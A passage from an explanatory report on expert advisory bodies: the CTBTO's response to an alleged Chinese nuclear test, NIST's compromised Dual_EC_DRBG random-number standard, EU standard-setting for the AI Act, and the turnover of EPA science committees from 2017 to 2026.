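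On February 17 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometers from Lop Nor, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 Universal Time. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. ThePrint reported that the station, PS23, belongs to the CTBTO's network.

In a second statement the same day, Floyd confirmed that the system had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart, and gave approximate coordinates for both (CTBTO, 2026). He said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so their cause could not be determined with confidence from this data alone.

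### What one weak signal could show

NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological foundation that runs Norway's data center, examined the signal independently and published its findings on February 19. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR could not locate the event precisely and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

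Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, estimated that an ordinary explosion with this signal would have a yield of perhaps tens of tons. If the explosion took place in a large cavity, he said, the yield might have been hundreds of tons or even a kiloton (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

The range is wide because nobody outside China knows whether there was a cavity or how well it worked. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which expected a cavity in hard rock to reduce the apparent yield by a factor of only 20 to 40, compared with 70 in the Mississippi salt dome. If the signal looked like that of a 20-ton explosion, the true yield would be 400 to 800 tons in hard rock, or 1,400 tons in salt. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nor well suited to decoupling because of its salt lake, but Liang notes that China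 conducted its known tests there in granite and other rock. The lower factors are therefore more plausible, unless China used a new part of the site.

These calculations show that a hidden test was possible, but not that one took place. The two events also complicate Yeaw's claim of a single explosion. The CTBTO's coordinates for them are nearly 60 kilometers apart, although locations based on such weak signals may be very inaccurate.

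Kitov looked for small events that the ordinary analysis might have missed. He used waveform cross-correlation, which compares new recordings with those of known events nearby. If two events are close together, their waves take almost the same path and have a similar shape, so the method can find a signal too weak for the usual detector. Kitov had only the date of the alleged test, so he searched three days of data from a large area around Lop Nor, using 76 known events as templates for comparison.

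The search found 30 possible events, 12 of them on June 22. Most were in places with known earthquakes or industrial activity, and 20 of the 30 occurred between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested mining. No analyst had confirmed them, and Kitov did not identify any as a likely nuclear test. At distances of a few hundred kilometers, the method works best when the known event was within several kilometers of the new one. Kitov took his patterns from events in the bulletin since 2003, none of them a known Chinese nuclear test, so the search could have missed an explosion in a new place.

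Satellite images did not settle the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared pictures of the site's northern tunnels from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and found no significant changes. They noted that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

Seismologists can reach firmer conclusions about larger events in the same region. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event occurred near the test site. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, found that the event's waves resembled those of earlier earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. China's last ten known tests at Lop Nor, from 1990 to 1996, had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). The waves from a magnitude 2.75 event would be roughly 140 times smaller than those from the weakest of these tests.

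No other government had confirmed the accusation by February 17, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic data. The United States may have had secret intelligence, but the public evidence is too weak to show whether China tested a bomb.

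### A neutral body below its threshold

Floyd kept within the CTBTO's role by reporting what its instruments had recorded and leaving the cause open. But many people would take his first statement, that the monitoring system "did not detect any event consistent with" a nuclear test, to mean that the stations had recorded nothing unusual. Eleven days later he confirmed two small events at the time Yeaw had just given. The two statements are compatible, since a signal can be too weak to show the features of an explosion. The CTBTO may also not have known which signal the United States meant until Yeaw gave the time.

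Floyd's claim of October 2025 is harder to defend, because the system reliably detects only explosions above 500 tonnes, not every test. In April 2026, amid fears of a secret Iranian test, he acknowledged that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below that level, as Rudaw reported. If he had regularly mentioned this limit before the dispute, China would have found it harder to present a lack of detection as proof of innocence.

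A country planning a secret test still can't assume that a test below 500 tonnes will go unnoticed. Chalmers and Wingo cite the National Academies' estimate that a country would have to keep its test below 100 tons to have a 90 percent chance of evading the seismic network. Between these two levels, the CTBTO may identify a test but can't guarantee it. This uncertainty may deter a government that would lose a great deal by being caught.

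Giving the secretariat the power to judge would probably not have resolved the 2020 case, because NORSAR, which was free to give its opinion, concluded that the evidence was insufficient. An early inspection would have been more useful. The National Academies thought inspectors would very likely find evidence of a test above about 100 tons, for example by looking for radioactive gas underground. By the time the United States made its accusation public, more than five years later, the short-lived gases would have decayed.

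### Running the system without a treaty in force

The treaty will take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. By February 2026, 178 countries had ratified it, and CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) later announced one more. Nine of the 44 have still not ratified it: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either.

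Until then, the CTBTO can build and operate stations and distribute their data, but it cannot conduct inspections, and members cannot use the treaty's deadlines to demand an explanation. Governments supply data largely by choice. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site killed five nuclear specialists, and within days several Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary. The stations later resumed transmitting, but they had stopped when other countries most wanted their readings.

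Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States' position. It remained a signatory and kept its stations in the network. In 2025 the CTBTO trained Russian station operators at Dubna and worked on replacing equipment at several Russian stations. The withdrawal added another obstacle to the treaty's entry into force but did little immediate damage to the monitoring.

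Late payments are a more direct threat to the monitoring. The CTBTO's 2025 budget was about $139 million. By the end of the year it had collected about 84 percent of the contributions due, down from about 95 percent of the dollar contributions and 93 percent of the euro contributions a year earlier. Only 104 countries had paid in full. Member states also froze the 2026 and 2027 budgets without allowing for inflation, although many stations have old equipment. In 2025 the CTBTO completed or was working on 62 projects to replace it. The European Union urged countries in August 2026 to pay their arrears, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

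Countries have kept most of the system running anyway and have largely refrained from testing. By January 14, 2026, more than eight years had passed since the last declared or detected nuclear test, the longest period since 1945, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). The record cannot exclude tests too small for the network to detect, and the treaty's norm against testing is only one possible reason for the restraint. The United States, for example, has data from more than a thousand past tests and can use computer simulations to maintain its weapons.

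The CTBTO also prepares for on-site inspections, which it has no right to carry out until the treaty takes effect. It has trained about 240 people as inspectors. After Sri Lanka withdrew as host, the CTBTO planned a full field exercise in Namibia for 2026, the first since 2014. For now, inspectors could visit a real test site only if its owner invited them. Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China arrange visits to one another's sites, which would not require the treaty to be in force.

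## Standards bodies and a compromised cryptographic standard, 2006 to 2026

The CTBTO's experts report what their instruments recorded and leave governments to judge what it means, but committees that write technical standards often decide more themselves. A technical standard is an agreed specification for making, measuring or testing something, such as a screw thread, a crash helmet or a method of encryption. Most of the people who negotiate standards work for companies, and governments may later write them into law.

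### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

Private standards bodies usually work by consensus, which means that a committee revises its draft until most members agree and it has considered the remaining objections. In a 2014 review of NIST, Fran Schrotter of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits such bodies in the United States, recommended safeguards including written procedures, a balance of interests, protection against dominance by one member, public comment and a right of appeal. In Europe, national standards bodies send the experts and vote on the final text.

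Almost anyone with a relevant interest can ask to take part, but participation may require membership fees, travel and years of an expert's working time. A company whose products will have to meet the standard can treat this as a business expense, while a charity or university department often can't afford it. Many bodies also sell their standards, so outsiders may have to pay before they can check them for mistakes.

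Nobody has to follow a voluntary standard until a customer or a law requires it. Under US policy, federal agencies should use consensus standards where they can, and regulators may cite them in binding rules. The EU has had a more systematic arrangement since 1985. Its product safety laws set out essential requirements and leave the technical details to "harmonised standards", which the European Commission requests from recognized private bodies. If the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, officials presume that a company following it complies with the law. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method meets the essential requirements.

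NIST writes some standards itself, including those for cryptography. A 2002 law made it responsible for security standards for the federal government's unclassified computer systems. Companies and foreign governments also adopted many of these standards, partly because suppliers did not want to make separate products for the federal government and partly because cryptographers trusted NIST's work.

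NIST is not a regulator and can't fine a company or ban its product, so engineers can discuss a weakness with its staff without handing evidence to an enforcement agency. Its staff also have no legal case to win. Both facts make NIST more credible, and companies' cooperation makes its standards more useful. But as the AD-X2 affair showed, other agencies can turn NIST's technical findings into something much like regulation. Outside the federal government, people can stop using its standards when they lose confidence in them.

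### A random-number method with a hidden key

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. A computer usually makes them by collecting a small amount of unpredictable data, called a seed, and expanding it into a long stream of random-looking numbers. An attacker who can predict that stream can work out the keys, however strong the encryption algorithm is.

In 2006 NIST published a guide with four methods for the stretching. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts those of others, had supplied one of them, called Dual_EC_DRBG. It used an elliptic curve, a set of points that mathematicians can add together by a special rule. A computer can easily add a point to itself a huge number of times, but nobody knows a practical way to work out that number from the result.

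The method has two fixed points, *P* and *Q*. At each step the computer holds a secret number *s*. It takes its output from *s* × *Q* and its next secret number from *s* × *P*. Suppose that the person who chose the points first picked a number *d* and then set *P* = *d* × *Q*. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × (*d* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

The result gives the next secret number, and with it all the later output until the computer adds a fresh seed.

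As an example with ordinary numbers, suppose *Q* is 7 and *d* is 3, so *P* is 3 × 7, or 21. If the secret *s* is 5, the output is 5 × 7, or 35, and the next secret is 5 × 21, or 105. Anyone who sees the output and knows *d* can multiply 35 by 3 to get the next secret. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find *d* by dividing 21 by 7, but nobody can do the equivalent division on a suitable elliptic curve.

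The real method outputs only part of each result. On the smallest of its curves, it drops 16 of 256 bits, so the holder of *d* must try at most 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

Testing the output could not reveal whether anyone knew *d*, so users needed to know how the points were chosen. NIST could have generated them in public, using a procedure that prevented anyone from knowing *d*, but it used the points the NSA provided.

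### Warnings before and after publication

The method came to NIST through a banking standards committee accredited by ANSI. The committee began work on random numbers in 1998 and added the NSA's proposal in 2003. NIST and NSA staff worked on the committee's standard and NIST's guide at the same time. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) contains reports by seven outside experts who assessed the NIST staff's reconstruction of what had happened.

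One of them, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, reports that NIST staff asked in October 2004 who had generated the points and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. A patent application dating from January 2005 described how the points could contain an "escrow key" and how to prevent this. In 2006 researchers found a different fault. The output had a slight statistical bias, which a random-number method is not supposed to have.

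NIST could have removed the bias and made the hidden key useless in practice by dropping more bits from each output. If the method had dropped 120 bits instead of 16, the holder of *d* would have had more than a trillion trillion trillion possibilities to check. The NSA said the change was unnecessary, and NIST agreed to leave the method as it was.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible back door at a major cryptography conference. They showed that whoever chose the points could have kept a key, but they did not show that anybody had. After the security writer Bruce Schneier publicized the problem that November, NIST said it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the method. A NIST employee later told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to standardize a method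 that could have one.

NIST let users generate their own points, but its guide advised them to use the NSA's. A product also had to include the NSA's points to pass NIST's certification program, and NIST knew of nobody who had asked to have other points certified. The NSA defended its points as a way to protect existing investments. Preneel found this argument very weak, because two devices can exchange encrypted messages even if they generate random numbers differently.

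The committee's habits made the method harder to remove. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, observed that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that one determined member wants and that seems harmless to the rest. That may be tolerable when the standard sets the size of a plug, but in cryptography one bad option can expose everyone who uses it. NIST included the banking committee's text in its own guide without enough independent checking.

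### The leaks of 2013

In September 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In April 2014 NIST removed it from the draft of a revised guide, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence in the algorithm. NIST published the final guide in 2015.

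Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA held *d*. Felten thought a trapdoor highly likely, and the MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest was almost certain of one, but Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign that NIST or the NSA had deliberately weakened the method. The NSA had a motive and the means, kept the origin of the points secret, and resisted a simple repair that would have removed any trapdoor. Together with the leaked description of the program, this makes an innocent explanation hard to believe.

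More than 50 certified products included Dual_EC_DRBG, though many used another method by default. Rivest thought the back door was designed so that only the NSA could use it, as long as the agency kept its key secret. Felten warned that it also made users less safe against other attackers. A later incident at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, supported his warning. In December 2015 the company disclosed unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers found that an intruder had replaced the *Q* in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG. Because the method allowed for a back door, anyone who knew the secret matching the new *Q* could have read traffic that customers thought was private, without needing the NSA's key.

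### What the reviewers found in 2014

NIST's director asked the Visiting Committee to examine the agency's cryptographic work. The committee had succeeded the one that proposed Allen Astin's return in 1953. It recruited seven experts from universities, ANSI, Google, Microsoft and Visa. Each expert wrote a separate report because the law on federal advisory committees did not allow them to write one jointly.

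Reviewers found that NIST had too few specialists. It had nobody with expertise in elliptic curves when it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. Its staff used their limited time on the methods they understood better and relied on the NSA for the rest. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, to give NIST at least two for each standard. Reviewers also found that NIST had handled criticism informally and kept such poor records that it struggled to explain its decisions.

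NIST could not stop working with the NSA, because the law required it to consult the agency. Under a written agreement in force until 2010, the two agencies could refer a disagreement about a security technique as high as the president, and NIST could not act until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought this might have amounted to an NSA veto.

The NSA also often gave good advice. When NIST's predecessor developed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s, the NSA pressed for a key of only 56 bits, which made the standard easier to break. But Felten credits the NSA with changes to another part of the design that protected the standard against a form of attack outside researchers discovered only years later. A standards agency without its own experts could not have told which advice was helpful and which was harmful.

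The visiting committee therefore said that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to "assess it and reject it when warranted". It also asked NIST's leaders to review the duty to consult the NSA and to request changes if it stopped NIST from developing the best standards.

The reviewers had little time and incomplete evidence. NIST answered their questions frankly, but nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting, and the NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before releasing it. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not tell whether anyone had pressured its staff or whether the agency had knowingly helped.

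### Repairs and the quantum competition

NIST began to name NSA employees as authors when they had helped write a document. According to its 2015 response to the committee, NIST would also publish comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It set out seven steps for managing a standard from the first proposal to withdrawal, and created an appeals process for people who thought it had broken its procedures. It put another $6 million into cryptographic security work. Romine (2014) reported in *NIST Cryptographic Standards Program* that NIST had published its agreement with the NSA and was reconsidering the terms.

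In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey doubted that better procedures would be enough. He put more hope in a changed culture, independent expertise and a recognition that well-funded attackers may try to corrupt standards from inside. His point is persuasive, because people had raised both faults in Dual_EC_DRBG and NIST had dismissed or minimized them. Requiring someone to answer every comment helps only if that person understands the comment and can act on it.

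The reviewers also wanted NIST to hold more open competitions. It had chosen its main encryption standard this way in 2000, selecting a Belgian design after cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates. In December 2016 it called for new methods that could resist quantum computers, which may one day break much of the encryption in use. It accepted 69 candidates for the first round and published them for anyone to attack.

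Outsiders broke some of the candidates very late. In early 2022 a researcher showed that a laptop could recover a key from one version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend. That summer two other researchers broke a version of SIKE, which NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour. NIST standardized neither scheme, and published its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024.

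This was a much better outcome than in 2007, when outsiders found a serious flaw in a method and NIST kept it anyway. But the competition took almost eight years and did not remove all suspicion. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped design several candidates, sued for records of the NSA's role and accused NIST of overestimating the security of one version of a winning design. NIST defended its assessment. An open competition makes it much harder to hide a key in a standard, but NIST still had to choose among the surviving candidates and still consulted the NSA, so people must trust its judgment about which design is best.

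### The case for private AI standards

The EU is using harmonised standards to fill in the details of its AI Act. Under the Act, high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, must meet requirements on data, accuracy, human oversight and security. Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards that would make these requirements specific enough for companies to follow and inspectors to check.

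Doing this through committees makes sense because legislators can't amend the Act whenever somebody invents a better test, and many of the people who understand the systems work for the companies that make them. A shared standard also spares a small company from working out alone what "appropriate" accuracy means, and lets it sell the same product throughout the EU.

But parts of the AI Act leave the committee much harder choices than the thickness of a cable. Suppose that 50 of 100 male applicants for a job are qualified, and 30 of 100 female applicants are. Software that makes no mistakes will select 50 men and 30 women. It would pass a standard that requires equal error rates but fail one that requires equal selection rates, which it could meet only by rejecting qualified men or selecting unqualified women. Engineers can measure both rates, but choosing between them means deciding what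 counts as discrimination.

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry dominates these committees and is writing the rules for its own products, including rules meant to protect fundamental rights. A strong industry presence does not prove that a standard is weak. Companies disagree with one another, and one that has already invested in safety may want strict rules for its competitors. Still, a trade union or patients' group with one overworked expert will struggle to follow several drafts at once.

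### Who watches the committee?

In its reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission described its supervision of JTC 21. Seven of its officials had registered to attend as non-voting observers. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission would assess each finished standard before citing it. The European Parliament or a member state could object after that. But the Commission said it had no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements.

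This division of labor is reasonable only if the officials can recognize a technical choice that weakens the law. The Commission decided to use its own experts for the assessment, which gives it a better chance of recognizing such a choice than NIST had with elliptic curves. But it knew less about who was writing the drafts. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for those writers' affiliations in 2025, the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them.

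The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires access to the finished texts. It has not decided whether the public may also see the minutes and the list of participants. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up this question in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). On November 27, she asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot force it to comply.

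NIST's experience with hidden NSA authorship suggests an obvious benefit to publishing participants' employers. The case for publishing full minutes is less clear, because members may be less willing to compromise, or to admit a weakness in their own products, if competitors and journalists can read what they said. Publishing each draft with the objections to it and the committee's answers would provide much of the needed transparency without recording every remark.

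### Two missed deadlines

The standards were due in April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then an extended deadline in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028.

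In October 2026 the two bodies published the first of the requested standards, on how a company that provides AI systems should manage quality. The rest were still in development. A standard creates the presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same presumption.

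These delays made the committee's work less relevant, because companies needed the details before the rules took effect. A private committee's slow progress also changed the law's timetable and postponed protections that elected legislators had already approved. The committee was not solely to blame, because the Commission made its request before the Act was final, and researchers had no settled methods for testing some of the properties that the standards were supposed to cover.

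In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and wider participation by small firms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It also wants clearer rules for "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready. These would reduce the committees' power to delay a law, but the Commission would then need enough experts of its own to write or choose the technical rules as well as review them.

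## Who sits on the EPA's science committees, 2017 to 2026

The EPA's administrator appoints the agency's two main outside committees, the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee. The EPA has had no shortage of qualified candidates, whereas NIST accepted the NSA's flawed random-number method partly because it had too few specialists of its own to judge it. But since 2017 each new administration has objected to the people its predecessor chose. The choice of advisers can make an air-quality limit easier or harder to defend in court.

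### The rule against grant holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone with an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that scientists who depended on EPA money could not judge the agency's work independently, and said that members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years. He also wanted more members from state, tribal and local governments, a wider geographic spread, and more frequent turnover.

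Grant money can influence a scientist, but the rule treated similar conflicts of interest differently. A university toxicologist with an EPA grant had to give up either the grant or the committee seat, while a toxicologist employed by a company the EPA regulated could keep both the job and the seat. The rule also excluded many leading specialists, because the EPA funds much of the research on air pollution. Inside Climate News' *Reset or Purge?* reports that the committees ended up with fewer university researchers and more industry consultants and supporters of deregulation.

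In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the EPA had not justified abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached a similar conclusion in April. Both courts held that the agency had to explain why it had changed its policy, but neither held that grants could never create a conflict of interest. The EPA then dropped the rule, which had influenced appointments for more than two years.

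### A review without its expert panel

In October 2018 Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the panel of about 20 specialists who were helping the seven-member clean-air committee review the limits on particle pollution. The EPA had often missed its five-year deadlines and wanted to finish this review by the end of 2020. It pointed out that the law assigned the review to the seven members.

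In the Environmental Protection Network's *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019), the dismissed specialists replied that the seven-member committee lacked the necessary depth and breadth of expertise, and that no group of its size could have it. In April 2019 the committee itself asked Wheeler to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one, but he gave it a pool of consultants instead.

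The committee's chairman, Tony Cox, a risk analyst with his own consulting firm, wanted stricter tests of whether particles caused the deaths associated with them. In a *Science* article described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Francesca Dominici and Gretchen Goldman objected that the committee's proposals would limit the kinds of health study the EPA could use. Cox was right that an association can have other causes, but nobody can assign people at random to breathe dirty air for twenty years, so a very strict test would exclude most of the evidence on long-term exposure. Dominici and Goldman thought the EPA would lose either way, because accepting the advice would fundamentally change how it assessed evidence, while ignoring its own advisers would weaken confidence in peer review.

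### Twelve micrograms, then nine

The committee could not agree on whether to keep the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Members who wanted to keep it stressed uncertainty about whether the particles caused deaths and illnesses. Those who wanted a lower limit cited studies that found harm in places where the air already met the current one. In December 2020 Wheeler kept the limit at 12, for much the same reasons as the members who had wanted to keep it.

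President Biden's administrator, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of both committees in March 2021. He said he had to "reverse deficiencies" in the earlier appointments (Guillén 2026, *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*). He cited the court ruling on grant holders and the loss of the particle panel. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had also found flaws in how the EPA selected members. Regan later reappointed some of the dismissed members.

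The new clean-air committee unanimously advised that a limit of 12 was too high. A majority recommended between 8 and 10, and a minority between 10 and 11. Regan chose 9 in February 2024.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's advice on the limit of 12 | No consensus | Unanimous that it was too high |
| Figure the administrator stressed | Average of the study means, 13.5 | Lowest study mean, 9.3 |
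| Annual limit | 12 | 9 |

The figures in the middle row come from studies that compare pollution with deaths or illness in a large population and report the mean concentration their subjects breathed. Wheeler averaged these means and got 13.5. Since that was above 12, he concluded that the existing limit gave enough protection. But the average doesn't show that some studies found harm among people who breathed cleaner air. Regan set the limit slightly below the lowest mean among the key US studies. He also had newer studies and gave weight to research that estimated pollution with computer models as well as monitors.

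New evidence explains part of the change, and the rest came from a choice about how cautious to be. Industry groups argued that Regan's evidence supported a limit of 10. The EPA had calculated that a limit 15 to 18 percent above a study's mean would generally keep exposure below the levels most strongly linked to harm. For a mean of 9.3, that gives a limit of 10.7 to 11. Regan wanted to protect people in the most polluted places too, where the air can be dirtier than the regional average.

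The decision matched the advice fairly well both times, though a divided committee left Wheeler free to choose either side. The effect of the new members is difficult to separate from that of the new studies. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), two people served on the committee in both reviews. One of them supported a standard of 12 in the first review but decided it was inadequate in the second, after seeing the latest evidence.

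### The dismissals of January 28, 2025

Eight days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed all the members of both committees by email. *‘Do what y’all need to do’* (Reilly, 2025) describes about 100 pages of internal messages about the decision. They contain no discussion of the reasons, but the EPA had blacked out what appear to be drafts of the dismissal email. The career official who ran the committees' staff office learned of the decision late that day and then had to forward the notices.

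The EPA told the members that it wanted scientific advice consistent with its legal obligations. In its May call for nominations, the EPA (2025) said it aimed to reverse the "politicization" of the committees under Biden. Project 2025, a conservative plan for the new administration, had recommended a wider range of scientific viewpoints and advisers without potential conflicts of interest.

The dismissed chairs rejected the charge of politicization. Jeremy Sarnat of Emory University, who had led the clean-air committee since October, told Inside Climate News that the EPA had appointed him as a scientist who studied air pollution and health. Christopher Frey, who had run the EPA's research office under Biden, called the dismissals a purge and warned that one purge sets a precedent for the next. He thought the circumstances in 2021 had been entirely different. Regan gave more specific reasons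 in 2021 and could point to outside findings, but Frey's warning also applies to those dismissals, because Regan removed everyone instead of filling seats as terms ended.

The clean-air committee was starting work on new recommendations for ozone when its members were dismissed. It then had no members for more than 13 months, although the law requires it to exist. The new committee first met on July 22, 2026, almost a year and a half after the dismissals.

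### Who joined in 2026

EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026) named the new clean-air committee on March 9. Cox returned as chairman. The other members were:

- Brian Joondeph, a physician at Colorado Retina Associates, an eye practice
- Fotios-Christos Kafantaris of Indiana's environmental agency
- Katherine Kistler of the steelmaker Nucor
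- Sabine Lange of the Texas environmental agency
- Sidney Marlborough of Orion Engineered Carbons, which makes carbon black
- Stanley Young of the consulting firm CGStat

Administrator Lee Zeldin said the members would give rigorous and independent advice. He also said that appointing two members from state agencies, for the first time in years, would give states a stronger voice. The law requires only one such member. States have to carry out the limits, so their staff know how monitoring and permits work in practice.

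None of the seven was listed with a university post. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group* objects that an unusual number have ties to polluting industries and the committee has limited expertise in research on health effects. Only two members work directly for industrial companies, so employment alone does not show industry control. The lack of expertise is a stronger objection, because a committee needs people who have done this kind of research and can answer critics such as Cox and Young, who have long questioned the statistical evidence linking particles to deaths. Such critics can also improve a review, and the Health Effects Institute included two such critics on the panel for its Harvard reanalysis.

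The Science Advisory Board looks quite different, with 21 of its 37 members listing a university affiliation, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (April 17, 2026). The chairman comes from a Virginia sanitation district. Five members work for large companies: two for the chemical maker Chemours, and one each for Dow, Corteva and ExxonMobil. Cox sits on this board too. Guillén drew attention to the Chemours employees and to a prominent critic of mainstream climate science.

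An administration can choose the board's members and still get advice it dislikes. During Trump's first term, the board sharply criticized several of the administration's draft rules, though Pruitt and Wheeler had by then appointed many of its members. Wheeler responded by ending ordinary members' role in choosing which proposed rules the board would examine, and Biden's EPA later restored that role.

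### The limit in court

Zeldin's EPA first tried to remove the 2024 limit on fine particles through the courts. In November 2025 it joined the industry groups and states that had sued, asking the D.C. Circuit to strike the limit down. Vargas (2026) points out in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* that if the court had agreed, the agency would not have had to write a new rule, take public comments or explain its decision.

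The court unanimously refused on June 26, 2026. The opponents argued that Regan had revised the limit outside the usual five-year cycle without the "thorough review" that the Clean Air Act requires. The judges held that this requirement applies only to the five-year reviews. The EPA may act sooner on new evidence if it explains its decision and meets the Act's health standard. The judges also rejected the argument that the EPA had to consider costs. The ruling on timing could also help Zeldin, because he could revise the limit without waiting for a full review.

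On August 28, business groups asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, repeating the arguments about thoroughness and cost (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). Twenty-five states also asked for review (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026, *U.S. Chamber Urges Supreme Court Review of EPA’s Air Rule*). The limit of 9 was still in force in mid-November, with no reported decision on the petitions (Jones, 2026, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*).

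A tighter limit immediately makes permits for new construction stricter, as the business groups complained in the petition that Chemnick quotes. But states do not have to plan how to bring polluted areas within the limit until the EPA decides which areas fail to meet it. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that on July 17 a federal judge in California ordered the agency to decide by February 6, 2027. In October the EPA published its intended list of failing areas. Some areas may still contest their readings because, as Jones notes, a common type of monitor may read too high.

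### Advice without an invitation

Some of the dismissed experts have carried on without the government. In October 2019, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sponsored a meeting of 20 members of the disbanded particle panel. According to Goldman (2019), in *The Experts Have Spoken*, the members concluded that the existing limits did not protect public health. They recommended an annual limit between 8 and 10 micrograms, sent their findings to Wheeler and presented them to the official committee, but Wheeler kept the limit at 12.

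Under Biden, a majority of the official committee recommended the same range as the earlier outside panel, 8 to 10. This agreement does not prove that the panel changed the outcome, because both groups drew on much of the same research and some scientists took part in both.

In July 2026 former members of the clean-air committee and its panels formed a similar group, the Independent Clean Air Scientific Advisory Group. It plans to review the EPA's science assessments and proposed limits, and to watch how the agency and its official committee work. Borst (2026) reports in *Dismissed EPA science advisers reconvene under nonprofits* that two nonprofits back the group, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Environmental Protection Network. Most of the network's members are former EPA employees, and the network opposes the Trump administration's policies.

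The administrator must answer the official committee but not these groups. The EPA must still respond to important public comments on a proposed rule, so a detailed criticism can enter the record and help somebody challenge the decision in court. Outside reviewers can also preserve an assessment for a later administration. Air-pollution researchers probably consider them at least as credible as the official committee. Manufacturers have less reason to accept the process as fair, because they had no say in choosing the members and the sponsors campaign for stricter rules.

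### Will judges keep listening?

*EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer at Foley Hoag, suggests that courts may start to doubt the committees' objectivity if every administration replaces their members. Its author had earlier claimed that an EPA limit would survive in court if and only if the clean-air committee agreed with it. That claim was always too strong, as the D.C. Circuit's 2013 ozone ruling had shown.

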